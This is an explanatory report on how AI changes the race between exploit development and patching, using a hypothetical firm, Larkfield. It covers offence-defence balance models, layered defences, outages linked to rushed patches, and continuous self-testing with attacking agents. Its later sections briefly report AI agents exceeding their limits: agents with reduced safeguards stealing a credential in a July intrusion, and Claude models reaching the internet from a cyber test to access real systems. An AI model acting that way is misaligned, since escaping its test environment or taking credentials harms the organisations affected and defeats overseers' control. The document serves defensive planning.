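The time to install a fix and the time to develop an exploit are both counted from the same starting point, such as the day somebody discovers the flaw. If the owner installs the fix before an exploit exists, the exposure is zero.

Suppose that attackers need 20 days to build an exploit for Larkfield's web shop, and that Larkfield has the fix running after 60 days.

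| Case | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 20 | Day 60 | 40 |
| AI halves both times | Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 |
| AI halves only the attackers' time | Day 10 | Day 60 | 50 |
| AI halves only Larkfield's time | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |

Speeding up both sides by the same proportion helps Larkfield, because its process is longer and so shortens by more days. The attackers also have less to gain from going faster. Even an instant exploit would add only 20 days to the original 40-day exposure, whereas Larkfield could eliminate that exposure by installing the fix within 20 days.

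The formula counts days, though, and leaves out how many attacks happen each day. If AI also lets attackers try twice as many targets a day, Larkfield faces as many attempts in 20 days as it used to face in 40. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) reaches a similar result for intruders who must get through several defences before anyone notices them. Speeding up both sides equally doesn't change the odds that a single attack succeeds, but it gives attackers time for more attacks.

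### Current times to exploit and to patch

Google's threat researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch came out. The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and a few zero-days that attackers used for months could lower it considerably. It therefore doesn't mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch.

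Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from when a flaw becomes public to when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to its list of exploited flaws. The median time fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025. CISA can list a flaw only after learning of an attack, so exploitation usually starts earlier than this figure suggests.

Patching takes far longer. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Claw Times gives an average of 74 days for serious flaws, a figure from the security company Edgescan that it took from another outlet.

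If attackers start seven days before a patch is released and an organisation installs it 90 days after release, the organisation is exposed for 97 days. Halving the installation time would remove 45 of those days, while ending the attackers' head start would remove seven. These figures come from different samples, so the total is only a rough guide, but slow installation seems to matter more than fast exploitation. The exploitation figures are from 2025, before Mythos Preview, and nobody has published equally good ones for the second half of 2026.

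Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. The change makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw within weeks. But if the maintainer has no patch ready by the deadline, publication helps attackers without speeding up the fix. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details so that users have time to install it, though many won't have done so by then, based on Moody's figure.

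### What helps each side

Defenders have the source code of their own programs, while an outside attacker often has only the finished product. Glasswing's partners also had a strong model months before most attackers. More importantly, defenders can change the system. A patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, and a check before release can keep a flaw from reaching users. Lohn adds that defenders can slow attackers by limiting data transfers, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

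Open-source projects lack the first of these advantages because attackers can read their code too. They often lack the third because nobody has time to write the patch.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers need only one weak point while defenders must protect everything. Attackers also don't have to test for side effects. JADEPUFFER's agent could wreck a database by mistake at no loss to the attacker, but a Larkfield administrator who wrecked one while installing a patch would have caused the damage the patch was meant to prevent.

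### What happens as both sides invest more

Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how it changes when both sides spend more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

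Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because an invader can go round it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. They call the first phase "gap exploitation" and the second "defensive saturation".

A simplified calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently. Attackers can use any flaw that they have found and the defenders have not fixed. The table shows how many that leaves them:

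| Share each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

As both sides find more flaws, the number attackers can use peaks at 25 and then falls almost to zero if defenders fix everything they find, but it keeps growing if they fix one in eight. In general, if each side finds a share q of the 100 flaws and defenders fix a share f of what they find, attackers have 100 × q × (1 − f × q) usable flaws. That number starts to fall only when q passes 1/(2f), which requires defenders to fix more than half of what they find.

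Roughly one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported had a patch in November. That share should rise, because many of the reports were recent, but a patch doesn't protect users who haven't installed it. For much open-source software, finding more flaws may therefore help attackers more than defenders for now, even though Garfinkel and Dafoe could be right about the long run.

Large organisations that fix their own code are probably closer to the turning point. Even there, Mozilla's tenfold increase between two versions of Firefox suggests that the earlier model missed most of the findable flaws. Each better model can reopen the gap until defenders have used it too. Companies that spend almost nothing on security may never reach the second phase. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the theory helps defenders only if they make the investment.

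Defenders can also rely on several layers of protection, so that one unpatched flaw isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Lohn calculates that if each layer fails 43% of the time and every attack is an independent attempt, ten layers let through about one attack in 4,600. Withstanding a thousand times as many attacks takes only eight or nine more layers.

This is encouraging, but it depends on attackers starting afresh each time. Lohn also models attackers who remember how to beat each layer. On average, they would get through the same ten layers after about 13 failed attempts. OpenAI's agents learned in this way and also shared what they learned. Lohn leaves out sharing because he expects attackers to keep their discoveries to themselves.

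Detection becomes essential against attackers who learn. In one of Lohn's examples, a network has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5%. Lohn assumes that defenders remove every attacker they detect and repair all the broken layers. Hugging Face's software raised alerts in July, but nobody acted on them in time, so they would not count as detections in his model.

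In an earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that it is very useful to decide which side has the advantage overall, because the goal is to help defenders either way. The 2026 evidence supports his view, since the answer is so different for Mozilla than for a project with one volunteer.

### Outages and the cost of haste

Installing patches faster reduces exposure, but a patch can break the system it is installed on. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA's failure grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions.

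The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the race to patch flaws found by AI. Microsoft, however, said its own outage did not stem from AI. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton connected future outages with modernising old systems, which is broader than emergency patching.

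The Washington Sun made a stronger claim. Citing three anonymous sources, it reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages resulted from attempts to fix weaknesses identified by AI. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) summarises the report. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the administration, because separate organisations can make separate mistakes under the same pressure. But the public evidence supports a connection with patching only for the NSA and perhaps the banks, not for the FAA's failure.

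*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials about hurried repairs. Old systems make the problem worse. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade computers that weren't designed for today's number of threats.

To reduce both risks, Larkfield should test most patches for a week and rush only those for flaws that attackers are already using or could easily reach. Suppose it installs 100 patches a year and two of them would break the web shop. Testing every patch for a week would prevent both outages but leave 100 flaws open for an extra week each. Rapid7 found confirmed exploitation of about 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025, so on average attackers would use fewer than one of the 100. But the exploitation rate has risen about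 eightfold since 2022, and if agents push it much higher, waiting a week will be harder to justify.

### Testing one's own systems with attacking agents

Patching doesn't fix a badly chosen permission or a shared password, but the continuous tests that OpenAI recommends could find them. In these tests, a company's own agents would try to break "security invariants", or rules that must always hold, in its live systems. One rule for Hugging Face might have been that no program handling users' datasets can obtain a cluster administrator's credential. An agent that tested this rule before July would probably have found the shared credential that OpenAI's agents later stole.

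The proposal fits the evidence from Glasswing fairly well. An organisation that finds a mistake in its own settings can usually correct it without waiting for a volunteer or a software company. Repeated tests also catch mistakes that appear after the annual security review. Testing a small network can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest cyber range cost an estimated $50, so daily runs at that price would cost about $18,000 a year. Testing a large company would cost more, and somebody would still have to deal with the results.

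OpenAI has not yet shown that the idea works. Its report says that its existing security teams are developing the tools and making the first assessments, with "additional work underway" towards continuous testing by autonomous agents. It does not say how many weaknesses the agents found or missed, or whether they disrupted anything.

The July intrusion shows the danger of such tests, because it began when OpenAI ran agents that had hacking skills and reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Security* page also lists a July notice about three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a cyber test and accessed real systems. An agent testing a live company would start much closer to valuable data than those agents did. It could also damage a service or produce so many alerts that staff ignore real ones.

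A careful company would therefore begin with a copy of its systems and a short list of rules to test. It would give the agents credentials that work nowhere else, block their internet access with controls they can't change, and make sure somebody can stop them at once. OpenAI is building a tool for stopping agents immediately. Tests on a copy will miss some mistakes that exist only in the live system, so the company would eventually need to test the live system too, with tighter limits on what the agents may change.

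The agents could also recreate Glasswing's backlog inside the company. If Larkfield's only administrator can fix five problems a week and the agents find 50, running them every day will mostly produce a longer list of unfixed problems, and anyone who steals that list will have a guide to the network. Larkfield would do better to test a few important rules each week and fix what it finds before running the next test.
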